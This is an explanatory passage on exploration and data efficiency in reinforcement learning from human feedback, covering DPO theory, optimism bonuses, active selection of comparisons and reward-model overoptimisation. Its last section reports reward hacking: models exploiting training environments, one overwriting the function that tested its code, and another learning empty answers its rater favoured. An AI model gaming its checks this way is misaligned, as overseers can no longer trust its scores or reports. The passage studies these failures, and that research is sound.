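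Their proof concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Read backwards, it gives every policy an implied reward:

implied reward = β × ln(policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the labels. In the online version, the updated policy then writes the next pair.

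When β is small, the best policy can give a good answer a high probability even if the reference policy almost never gives it. At β = 0.02, an advantage of one point multiplies an answer's odds by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. If the reference policy gives that answer once in a billion times, the best policy gives it almost always. But the learner cannot reliably estimate this advantage until someone has compared the answer with another, and a policy close to the reference will almost never produce it.

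Xie and colleagues construct a case with only two possible answers. With a probability that does not shrink as β does, every policy trained in the first ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds scores at least 1/8 of a point below the best policy. This period lasts about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Real training collects many comparisons per round, but a language model also has to learn about far more than two answers.

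### Bonuses for optimism

The standard remedy is optimism, which means the learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that is consistent with the labels so far. The learner earns a high reward if that view is right, and the next labels correct the view if it is wrong. The usual bonus for rarely tried actions requires counting how often each action has been tried. A language model has too many possible answers for this, so three groups in 2024 independently built optimism into training.

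Xie and colleagues call their method XPO. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. The learner then minimises

DPO loss + α × sum of ln(policy's probability for each past answer from the reference policy)

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The second term falls when the policy gives familiar answers less probability, so probability moves to answers that the reference policy would seldom write. The DPO loss limits this wherever labels have already shown a familiar answer to be better. In theory, the number of comparisons XPO needs no longer grows with exp(1/β), though it still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In a first test on a language model, XPO scored two or three points above the same training without the bonus on two chat benchmarks, but repeated runs can differ by three or four.

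*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea through the reward model. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, VPO favours the one under which the best policy would earn the most. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would fit the labels just as well while raising the best policy's expected reward by 10. VPO rules this out by fixing the average reward of a chosen calibration policy at zero. It then favours reward models under which the learner could beat the calibration policy by a wide margin. Reversing the sign of this bonus for optimistic reward models makes the learner cautious, which suits offline RLHF because no new feedback is collected to correct an overestimate.

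Unlike XPO, VPO takes both answers from the current policy. The third method, SELM, uses a bonus much like these.

### How optimism can miss the best answer

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that an optimistic learner can still choose the wrong comparisons for people to judge. Their first example has one prompt and three answers. The good answer, a₀, has a reward of 1, and the bad answers, a₁ and a₂, have a reward of 0. The reference policy and the learner's first-round policy both give all three equally often. The learner follows VPO, with a calibration policy that gives a₀ most of the time. This explanation assumes it always does, to keep the steps simple.

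1. The learner draws two answers. With a chance of (2/3)² = 44%, neither is a₀, and the rater can compare only bad answers.
2. The label says something about a₁ and a₂ relative to each other and nothing about a₀.
3. The learner adopts the most favourable rewards that fit. It measures success relative to a₀, so the future looks brightest if a₀ is as bad as possible and one of the others is as good as possible. It sets the reward of a₀ to 0 and the higher of the other two to r_max, the largest reward it considers possible.
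4. The new policy gives a₀ a probability of at most 1 / (2 + exp(r_max/β)).
5. The next round therefore almost certainly compares a₁ and a₂ again, and the learner is back at the second step.

The learner chooses the bad answers because it is uncertain how they compare with a₀. But it keeps comparing them with each other, so this uncertainty never falls. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, every policy after the first stays at least half a point below the best one for ½ × exp(r_max/β) rounds.

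| r_max/β | Highest chance of drawing a₀ per answer | Rounds without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 74 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 11,000 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 243 million |

According to Li and Yan, the best β for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02. Even if rewards range over only one point, that puts r_max/β between 50 and 100.

One fix is to take one answer from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, but this can fail when the calibration policy is a poor baseline. The learner would compare potentially good answers with the baseline it measures them against. XPO and SELM can be seen as doing this, with the reference policy as the baseline. The second example shows how the fix can fail. The rewards are 0 for a₀, r_max for a₁ and r_max − 2 for a₂, and the reference policy nearly always gives a₀.

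Suppose r_max is 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a₁ beats a₀ 99.995% of the time and a₂ beats it 99.97% of the time. Raters almost always prefer either answer to a₀, so hundreds of labels may not show which of the two is better. If raters compared a₁ with a₂ directly, a₁ would win 88% of the time, and a handful of labels would probably be enough to show that it is better. Similarly, if people compared the corridor and the courtyard only with a half-hour detour through the car park, they would not learn which of the two is faster.

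If the reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ once in κ answers each, the trouble can last for the smaller of κ and ½ × exp(r_max) rounds. With κ = 1,000 and r_max = 10, that is 1,000 rounds. The guaranteed harm is smaller than in the first example, with a 1/64 chance of losing 0.01 per round. With a weak KL penalty, however, a learner stuck in this way gives a₁ and a₂ about equally often and loses close to a full point each time. This is consistent with the guarantee for XPO, which already contains a factor exponential in the range of rewards.

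### Comparing each policy with its predecessor

Li and Yan fix both failures by updating the baseline during training. In each round, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. The learner also measures its optimistic reward estimates relative to its current policy instead of a fixed one.

In the first example, suppose the learner has settled on the two bad answers, which are now the baseline. The most favourable estimate that fits the labels is that a₀ is much better than these answers. The next policy therefore gives a₀, and the rater compares it with a bad answer from the previous policy. In the second example, the baseline soon stops giving the terrible a₀, so raters start comparing a₁ with a₂.

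After T rounds, the regret of this method is at most proportional to T raised to the power

(β + 1) / (β + 2)

The other factors grow only polynomially, as fixed powers of the number of answers, the range of rewards and similar quantities. The exponent of T is 0.52 at β = 0.1, close to the 0.5 (√T) that is usual in reinforcement learning, and 0.67 at β = 1. The earlier optimistic methods had guarantees of order √T, but multiplied by exponential factors. Li and Yan conjecture that a learner must accept slower progress over time to avoid those factors.

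The proof covers a single prompt and a fixed list of answers, and the bound grows at least with the square of the list's length. This makes the bound useless for a language model, which has a practically endless number of possible answers. Language models may still benefit from the idea behind the bound, which is to take pairs from policies of similar and improving quality so that raters' choices are not obvious in advance.

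### Newer bonuses

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, question whether the earlier bonuses encourage exploration at all. They prove that, under a KL penalty, favouring reward models that predict a high value can lead to the same policies as using no bonus. Intuitively, adding a constant to every reward raises the predicted value without changing any choice. Under several related penalties, such a bonus pulls the policy towards answers the reference policy already gives often. The KL result leaves out the fixed zero point that VPO uses to prevent a constant shift in rewards, so it is weaker evidence against VPO than against the general method. Their own bonus more strongly encourages answers that are rare under the reference policy, and it generally did better than the earlier ones in tests on language models.

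Rarity under the reference policy is only a rough guide to what people have yet to judge. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compute the bonus from past comparisons in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They describe each answer by a list of numbers taken from the language model's internal activity, and each pair of answers by the difference between the two lists. The bonus is large if past comparisons contain few differences in a similar direction. In the simplest case, with one direction and standard settings, the bonus after n comparisons is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), so it falls to half its initial value after 3 comparisons and to a tenth after 99.

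This bonus depends on the labels, so it can keep a type of answer under consideration even if it did badly in one or two early comparisons. The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers describing an answer. If those numbers don't reflect whether a claim is true, a false answer and a correct one can look like the same well-explored type.

### When greedy sampling is enough

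Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can do well without any bonus. Their learner fits a reward model to the labels so far and adopts the policy that is best under the model's estimates and the KL penalty, without adjusting those estimates for uncertainty. In each round, this policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. Unlike the greedy robot that never returned to the courtyard, this learner keeps choosing at random, because the best policy under a KL penalty is random.

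They write η for 1/β and assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(ηr) and rescales them, so for any possible rewards

exp(−η) ≤ policy's probability / reference policy's probability ≤ exp(η)

A few unlucky labels cannot reduce an answer's probability to zero. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer 10% of the time. At η = 1, every policy the learner might adopt gives it between 3.7% and 27% of the time. At η = 5, the probability can differ from the reference policy's by a factor of up to 148, so the lower limit falls to 0.07% and the upper limit has no effect. The reference policy thus provides the exploration, because it generates half the answers and the learner's policy must stay close to it.

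Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of T, much more slowly than √T. But the bound also contains the factor exp(η). The last column of the table shows exp(η) times the logarithm of T for a million rounds, leaving out the factors that depend on how complicated the rewards are.

| η | β | Largest change in an answer's probability | exp(η) × ln(1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 38 |
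| 5 | 0.2 | 148 times | 2,050 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,000 times | 304,000 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 7 × 10²² |

With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner can lose at most about a million points in a million rounds, so by this rough measure the bound is uninformative once η passes about 11.

The proof is therefore compatible with the failures that Li and Yan found. Wu and colleagues study how regret grows with longer training at a fixed penalty, while Li and Yan study how long a learner can stay stuck as the penalty gets weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1, r_max/β equals η, and exp(η) appears in both results. At η = 10, a learner that loses half a point in each of 11,000 rounds has a regret of 5,500, far below the logarithmic bound.

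In the example with one good answer and two equally bad ones, VPO misses the good answer, a₀, because both answers in each pair come from its own policy. Greedy sampling would probably find it within a few rounds, because the second answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, which gives a₀ a third of the time. The example with a poor baseline could be a problem for any learner that always compares with the reference policy, but only when rewards differ widely. If they differ by at most one point, the best answer beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so comparisons with a poor answer still show how good the other one is.

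A strong penalty also makes the task easier by limiting how far the policy should move from the reference policy. At η = 1, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times can become at most 2.7 times as common, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. At η = 50, the policy may need to give that same answer every time. Xie and colleagues similarly note that a KL penalty does not by itself produce exploration when β is small. Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism in simulations with six possible actions, but these simulations used η = 1, where little exploration is needed.

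Settings like InstructGPT's are much closer to η = 50, so the theory does not guarantee that greedy sampling works there. It also does not show that greedy sampling fails there, because the failures come from examples built to be difficult. Passive sampling depends most on how often the reference policy already gives good answers, which a developer can check before adding a bonus or buying a large batch of labels. If an expert reads 100 of its answers to a hard prompt and several are good, raters will soon see good answers through ordinary sampling. If none are good, the true rate is probably below 3%, and it may be cheaper to have someone write a good answer than to wait for one.

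## Does choosing comparisons carefully save labels? Tests on language models

Theory hasn't settled whether ordinary sampling is enough at the weak KL penalties developers often use, so experiments are needed. Developers can try to save labels by collecting them online, on the current policy's answers, and by choosing which of those answers people compare. Online collection has helped in most tests, including two with human raters. Results on choosing pairs conflict, and nearly all come from simulated raters.

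### Labelling the current model's answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared two ways of training a model to summarise Reddit posts. Offline training used labels only for the original model's summaries, while online training kept collecting labels as the policy improved. People preferred the online model's summaries 71% of the time, and the offline model's were often inaccurate. When the task was to continue a text in a given style, offline training worked about as well, perhaps because such tasks need very few labels.

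In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's data mostly compared answers from an early model. Only a third of the second model's data came from that early set. Another third compared answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and the rest compared answers from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The newer answers were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the early answers and 67% of the time on answers from the RLHF-trained models. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, the researchers collected labels on answers from several versions of the policy at once.

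Online labels do not help every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models for two rounds with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. An AI preference model compared answers from an existing dataset to produce the offline labels, and compared the model's own answers to produce the online labels. The table shows the change in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The scores correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

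| Model | Round 1, offline | Round 1, online | Round 2, offline after offline | Round 2, online after offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs good answers to refine what it has learnt. Zephyr apparently moved from the first stage to the second after one round.

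Online labels may also make training more stable. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), the scores of two models rose and then fell as training with offline labels continued. With online labels, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than it had with offline ones, while the 8-billion-parameter model only matched its best offline result.

### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

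The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts on topics such as coding, mathematics and writing. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored two answers to each prompt, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring one answer, and chose between them at random with that probability.

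The full method repeats four steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks, called heads, each predict the rater's choice for every pair, using the reward model's internal description of the answers.
3. The simulated rater labels the pair on which the predictions vary most.
4. The new labels update the reward model and the heads, and the reward model's scores then guide an update of the policy.

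A hundred heads trained on the same labels could all make the same predictions. Each head therefore includes a random network that training never changes, so the heads' predictions differ until labels bring them together. For a prompt asking whether a sentence was positive or negative, the method paired "positive" with "Neutral". The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have taught the model almost nothing.

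With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold saving reflects both online collection and the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic version, which retrained the models after every 25,600 labels, and an online version, which updated them after every 64 but picked two of the sixteen answers at random. The difference between the online version and the full method shows roughly what using uncertainty added. Periodic and online training helped but did not match the full method, as The Salt's newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* points out. Asghari and colleagues plot all four results but give a numerical saving only for the full method. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), suggests that selection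 helps by itself. It kept the language model fixed and found that choosing questions by uncertainty produced a good reward model with far fewer labels.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted each method's win rate against the original model with the formula

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b come from the fit. If both curves follow this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match n labels under the full method grows as n^k, where k is the ratio of the two values of b. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that k is about 2.2. If k were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The offline measurements stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000.

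### The affirmative nudge

Online training had a problem of its own. With earlier online algorithms, the policy improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but left the policy worse than it could have been. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number ε, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that trains the policy:

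signal for an answer = predicted chance that it beats the other answer − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for the first answer and −0.2 for the second. With ε = 0.05, they are +0.25 and −0.15, so the update still favours the better answer but pushes the worse one down less.

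Making a bad answer less likely doesn't determine which answers become more likely instead, so probability may move to strange answers that nobody has judged. A plausible reason the nudge helps is that it favours answers the policy already gives, which should slow that drift.

The nudge also made it practical to keep training a single policy as labels arrived. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method.

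### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached a very different conclusion using online DPO, in which a rater compares the current policy's own answers. Their selection rule first picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write. From these, it selects the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward, which DPO calculates from how much training has changed each answer's probability.

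The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The simulated raters were three reward models and several versions of GPT-5. Training on random pairs gave a higher average win rate than training on selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and rater, including all six with a GPT-5 rater. For example, with GPT-5 as the rater, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected ones. Each result averages only three runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

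The main argument against the selection rule is that it saved no labels, but it also made each round of labelling and training take 20 times as long (181 seconds instead of 9). The extra time matters when a program supplies the labels almost for free, but it would matter less with human raters. At an assumed $4 per hour for the processor, it costs about 19 cents a round, while a single five-minute human comparison at $12 an hour costs $1.

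High win rates did not always mean better models. With the weakest reward model as rater, some policies beat their starting version more than 90% of the time while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. In another case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learnt to give only empty answers. Its rater, a reward model trained for safety, still preferred them more than 70% of the time, perhaps because an empty answer cannot be harmful.

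The clearest evidence for selection came from the same Gemma model. On the harmlessness task, training on random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one rater and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of where it started. The results for random pairs varied enormously between runs, which suggests that a few runs collapsed and the others were fine. Oh and colleagues therefore think selection may protect fragile models. But this protection was unreliable, since on general instructions a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points with selected pairs under one rater and gained 1.1 with random ones.

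### A large gap can mean there is little left to learn

The selection rule of Oh and colleagues has a weakness that follows from how DPO works. The size of each DPO update is roughly proportional to

1 − the probability the policy's implied rewards gave to the rater's choice

This factor is 0.5 if the implied rewards gave the chosen answer a 50% chance, and only 0.05 if they gave it 95%. A large implied gap usually means the policy has already learned which answer is better, so the label barely changes the policy unless it was confidently wrong.

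In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they tested an earlier version of this rule. The rule worked well for a Gemma model but did worse than random selection for a Llama-2 model, where it did well in the first round and badly later. They suggest that many of the confident predictions were wrong at first, so labels corrected them, but that later ones were mostly right.

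Their own rule estimates how a label would change the model's weights and favours pairs whose labels would change them in different ways from earlier labels. In each round it chose 50 pairs from 3,000. It beat random selection on summarisation and question answering with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, though the differences tended to be smaller for larger models. A reward model trained on human labels provided the labels and also scored the final answers, so these results could partly reflect that model's quirks.

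Lin and colleagues also showed that the best data depends on the model. They trained two versions of the same Gemma model on different examples and then gave both the same three sets of comparisons. The set that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. A developer who saves money by choosing labels for one model may therefore have to buy new ones for the next model.

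### Choosing pairs with a clear winner

A large gap in quality between two answers can be useful if another model measures it and the policy has not yet learnt it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models each answer every prompt. An ensemble of reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. They used two rules to choose which pair of answers to compare. DRTS draws a plausible set of scores and picks the best answer, then draws another set and picks the worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the most. A large language model then judged the chosen pair.

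The table shows improvements in benchmark scores on a 100-point scale. The first column of results is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the comparisons, and the second is for a reward model trained on the same data. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise.

| How the method chose the pair | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
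|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that are both probably good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Probably good against probably bad (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the two gap-based rules than with 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset. Choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing at random for DPO and about as well for the reward model.

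The method in the last row always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It collects no labels but still had the highest average after DPO, which casts doubt on the idea that better labels produced the gain. However, one benchmark accounts for much of its lead, and it did much worse with two other training methods. For DPO, the contrast between the answers can matter more than the information in the label. If the larger model nearly always wins, asking a person which answer is better provides almost no information, but training on the pair still moves the policy towards the better answer.

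A reward model benefits most from something in between. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in reward. In the simplest case, the reward depends on one measured feature of the answer, such as how many of the user's questions it addresses. If the two answers differ by x on this feature and each unit is worth about one point of reward, the information a label gives about the feature's true worth is

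P × (1 − P) × x²

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins. At x = 0 the information is zero, because the answers do not differ on the feature at all. It is 0.20 at x = 1, peaks at 0.44 near x = 2.4 and falls to 0.17 at x = 5, where the result is almost certain. At the peak, the better answer wins about 92% of the time, so the most useful comparison is far from a coin toss.

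### Why the experiments disagree

A separate reward model lets a developer use different pairs for labelling and for training. Asghari and colleagues had a simulated rater label the most uncertain pairs, which improved the reward model. They then trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers, which needed no labels. In Oh and colleagues' online DPO, each labelled pair has to provide both new information and a useful contrast. This difference probably explains part of the conflict, though no experiment has changed only this factor.

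The newest test, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), combines online DPO with an ensemble of reward models. Each reward model votes for the best of twenty answers to a prompt. If the votes are split, the rater labels an uncertain pair. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The reward models learn only from the rater's labels, not from their own.

The table shows the final AlpacaEval 2 score and the number of labels collected. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble but queries the rater more often.

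| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% with 64,000 | 14.2% with 45,300 | 15.3% with 31,500 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 8.8% with 64,000 | 11.5% with 45,300 | 11.7% with 27,300 |
| Llama-3 8B | 40.5% with 38,400 | 44.4% with 27,300 | 44.4% with 18,300 |

AERO scored clearly higher than SEA only on the Qwen model, but it used about a third fewer labels in all three cases. Singhal and colleagues also tested a version that requested labels for random prompts at the same rate. On the smaller Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels the two versions shared. This is good evidence for choosing prompts by disagreement, but it doesn't show how much the choice of pairs helped, because both versions chose pairs the same way.

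The studies also differ in what they compared their methods with:

| Study | Main baseline | Separate reward model | Policy size | Simulated rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline RLHF | Yes | 9B | Reward model with random errors |
| Oh and colleagues | Random online pairs | No | 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Lin and colleagues | Random online pairs | No | 2B to 7B | Reward model |
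| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs from 30 models | Only to choose pairs | 8B | Language model |
| Singhal and colleagues | Online DPO and SEA | Yes | 1B to 8B | Reward model without random errors |

Offline RLHF is the easiest baseline to beat, because any online method also gains from fresh answers. Compared with random online pairs, careful selection saves fewer labels, and the amount depends on the selection rule. Oh and colleagues suspect that modern models already write answers varied enough for random pairs to be sufficiently informative, and that selection may help even less with larger models. Asghari and colleagues saw a benefit at 9 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the conflicting results. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result is weak evidence against rules based on disagreement between reward models.

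### Tests on human labels

In the most direct test with human choices, selecting comparisons carefully did not save labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, hid the labels that people had given to 92,858 comparisons of summaries. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the comparison whose prediction was closest to 50%, choosing by disagreement within an ensemble, and Thompson sampling. None of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

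Gleave and Irving suggest two reasons. People's choices were close to 50/50 on some pairs, and a rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% picks exactly those. The ensemble's members also started from the same pretrained language model, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their disagreement and their error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Asghari and colleagues include fixed random networks in their model's heads, which should help with this second problem, but their test used only simulated choices. Gleave and Irving's test could also understate the benefit of selection, because the program could choose only among existing pairs, not pairs with new answers.

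Results were similarly mixed on a simpler task, sorting texts into categories. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight selection methods on 9,000 texts, each labeled by nine or ten crowdworkers. No method was consistently best. Methods that asked several people about the same text tended to do better than those that looked for the single best person to ask. The workers' average accuracy ranged from 56% on film plots to 79% on consumer complaints, and all ten workers gave the wrong category for 89 of the 3,000 news articles. These were category labels rather than preferences, but they show errors that a simulation with independent mistakes would miss.

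Simulated raters do not get tired, skim a long answer or misread a question. Asghari and colleagues' rater makes random errors, but they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes. The rater used to train AERO makes no random errors. Human errors could cancel the saving in labels if selection favours pairs that are hard to judge. Suppose people are right about 75% of random pairs but only 65% of selected ones. By the formula for right/wrong labels, each answer then carries at most 0.19 bits for random pairs and 0.07 for selected ones. The selected pairs would have to be nearly three times as useful per bit to match random pairs, and more useful still if they also took longer to read.

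A developer can test whether selecting comparisons saves labels before committing a large budget. The developer would spend half of a pilot budget on random pairs from the current policy and half on selected pairs, and record how long each label takes. New raters would then compare the two resulting models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a 57% win rate for selection but not a 52% one. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons, which could cost more than the labels that selection saves on a small project.

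## How poor feedback shows up in learned behaviour

A wrong label does harm only once the policy produces the behaviour it concerns. Suppose a language model puts an invented statistic into one answer in 1,000. Raters find such answers persuasive and have no time to check them, so the reward model scores them one point too high. If all answers otherwise get the same score, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 invents a statistic in 0.3% of its answers. At β = 0.1 it does so in 96%, because the one-point error then multiplies the original odds by exp(10), or about 22,000.

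Exploration determines which errors in the feedback the policy finds, so the harder it searches against a fixed set of labels, the less a developer can trust its scores. In some tests in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found an exploit by chance, received a reward for it and used it more and more. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model could earn reward by overwriting the function that tested its code. It learnt to do this in every run, within only about 80 to 100 training steps.

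### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised for higher scores. Using human raters would have required too many labels, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons and then optimised against those.

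In the simplest kind of optimisation, best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This moves the output a KL distance of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy. If d is the square root of that distance, the true reward follows

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate at which quality rises, and β (not the β of the KL penalty) is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 10 it has fallen back to its starting level, and beyond that the answers are worse than at the start.

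Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach the peak with β = 0.1, but only 43 with a worse reward model, for which β might be 0.3.

| Answers to pick from | d | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.7 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term is β ln d instead of βd. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so distances can't be compared between the two methods.

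Random errors in the reward model can't explain why the curve falls. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and the two vary equally. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its true reward is then expected to be 1 point above average, because random error accounts for the other point. More search still improves the answers, but only half as fast as the scores rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the labelled data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep raising its score for length, even when the extra text no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

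### How the number of labels changes the curve

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold, more labels raised the peak true reward and reduced overoptimisation. Training on the same labels four times instead of once did not change the true reward, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. Larger reward models also did better. The size of the policy hardly affected when the true reward peaked, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

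DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO's win rates rise and fall in the same way, and that the formula used for reinforcement learning fits them well.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL distance of K from the reference policy, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

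√(the smaller of ln M and K)

A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers is on average at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, and this bound grows very slowly. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4.

The rule also suggests that K should grow in step with ln M, so each doubling of the labels justifies optimising to a KL distance about 0.7 greater. For best-of-n, twice as many labels justify picking from about twice as many answers. The right starting level for K depends on how well labels for one prompt carry over to others.

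Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. For the smallest of these, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but it barely distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M. The pattern held when random errors changed a third of the labels. The rule may not apply to online RLHF, because all the labels covered answers from a fixed policy and the theory assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose later comparisons.

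### Reward models that nobody updates

A reward model can fail even if all its training labels are correct. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a program compared clips of nine Atari games using the true game score. The agent and the reward model learnt together, with up to 6,800 labels spread over training. Ibarz and colleagues then stopped updating the reward models from successful runs and used each one to train a new agent from scratch.

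The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, and did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, even though having fully trained reward models from the beginning should have made their task easier. In those three games the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the new agents had found loopholes that the original agents never used and nobody had labelled.

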